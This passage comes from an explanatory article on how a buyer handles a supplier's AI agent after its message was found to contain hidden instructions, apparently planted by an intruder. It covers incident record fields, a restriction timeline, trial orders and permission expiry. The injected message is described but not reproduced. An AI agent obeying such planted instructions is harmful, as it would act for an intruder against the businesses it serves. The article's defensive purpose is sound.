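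Microsoft keeps risk detections for up to 90 days unless the company exports them. A detection from 10 May would be gone by 8 August, seven weeks before the buyer's checks are due to end. Microsoft also advises administrators to run a blocking policy in report-only mode, its version of the routers' test mode, before enforcing it.

On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) previewed an extension to AI agents of a system that grants privileged access only when needed and for a limited time. An agent's permissions can therefore expire on schedule, but the documented ways of clearing its risk still depend on an administrator remembering to do it.

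### What the buyer should record

A threat status needs an entry with enough detail for somebody else to end it correctly:

| Field | Entry for the supplier's agent |
|---|---|
| Act | A message contained hidden instructions; exact copy attached |
| Source | The buyer's scanner; an employee confirmed it on 12 May |
| Confidence | 90% on 10 May: 60% an intruder, 30% the supplier itself |
| Scope | Messages from agents that this supplier runs, and no other company at the same internet address |
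| Start | 10 May, the date of the message |
| End | 27 September at the latest |
| Renewal | Only a new confirmed attack restarts the term; retries and repeated alerts do not |
| Who may lift it | The security officer at any time, or software at the end date or after seven clean trial orders; never the purchasing agent |
| What stays afterwards | The message, dates and outcome, in an archive that the purchasing agent does not search |

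The confidence field holds a dated estimate, so software can recalculate the risk on any later day. The estimate has separate parts for an intruder and for the supplier, so the buyer can remove one when new evidence arrives. Recording the source helps the buyer recognise a forwarded copy of its own warning.

Any sanction and the permission to read the forecasts each need their own entry, with a start and an end. If a single "status" field covers everything, whoever clears it in July will not know what they are restoring.

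### From 10 May to reinstatement

With those entries in place, the case might run as follows:

| Date | Threat status | Permission to read the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | The scanner flags the message, and a three-day restriction starts | The gate suspends access; the end date stays 30 June |
| 12 May | An employee confirms the attack and extends the restriction to 24 May | Suspended |
| 22 May | The supplier's logs point to an intruder; the buyer extends the restriction to 27 September at the latest | Suspended |
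| 8 June | An inspector verifies a clean installation, and trial orders begin | Suspended |
| 30 June | Four trial orders have gone well, and three remain | Expires |
| 13 July | The seventh order goes well, and the restriction ends | Nothing left to restore |

On 10 May, the software also notifies the supplier's human contact. The buyer does not penalize the supplier, because it gained nothing from the intrusion. The foundry keeps its access to the forecasts through the freight company.

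The clean installation lowers the risk to the 34% calculated earlier. The buyer then places one trial order every five days and waits for each result. The first order is worth €500 and each later one is worth €500 more than the last, so the buyer can lose at most €3,500 on any order. If a hostile agent would reveal itself in one order out of five, the risk falls to 17% on 30 June and just under 10% on 13 July, even without counting the passage of time. A bad order would end the trial and reset the count.

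The permission expires while the supplier's agent is still restricted. The expiry is easy to overlook because the gate was already refusing the agent. Software that lifted the restriction by restoring the settings of 9 May would reopen the forecasts on 13 July, two weeks after the permission had ended. The gate should instead check at every request that the permission is live and that no restriction suspends it. Access is then correct whether the permission or the restriction ends first. If the trial had finished on 22 June, the supplier's agent could have read the forecasts during the last eight days of the month.

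A new permission with a new end date, or compensation, is a better remedy for the supplier's lost access than extending the old permission, because a manager can then consider what the supplier still needs. The supplier might argue that the suspension should have paused the permission's term, as negotiations can pause a limitation period. It lost 51 days of access, and adding them after 13 July would keep the forecasts open until 2 September. But the buyer chose 30 June because the supplier needed the forecasts for a particular production plan, and nobody at the buyer has agreed to share them in August. A new permission or compensation is still better if the alarm was false, although the supplier's claim is then stronger because the buyer caused the loss.

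On 13 July, the buyer's software removes the standing denial from the ledger, archives the incident and sends a correction to every company that received the warning. It notifies the purchasing agent that the restriction is over and that the forecast permission ended on 30 June. The supplier's agent is now treated like the agent of any new supplier with seven clean orders. Its next order can be worth up to €4,000, and if it asks for the forecasts, the request goes to a manager.
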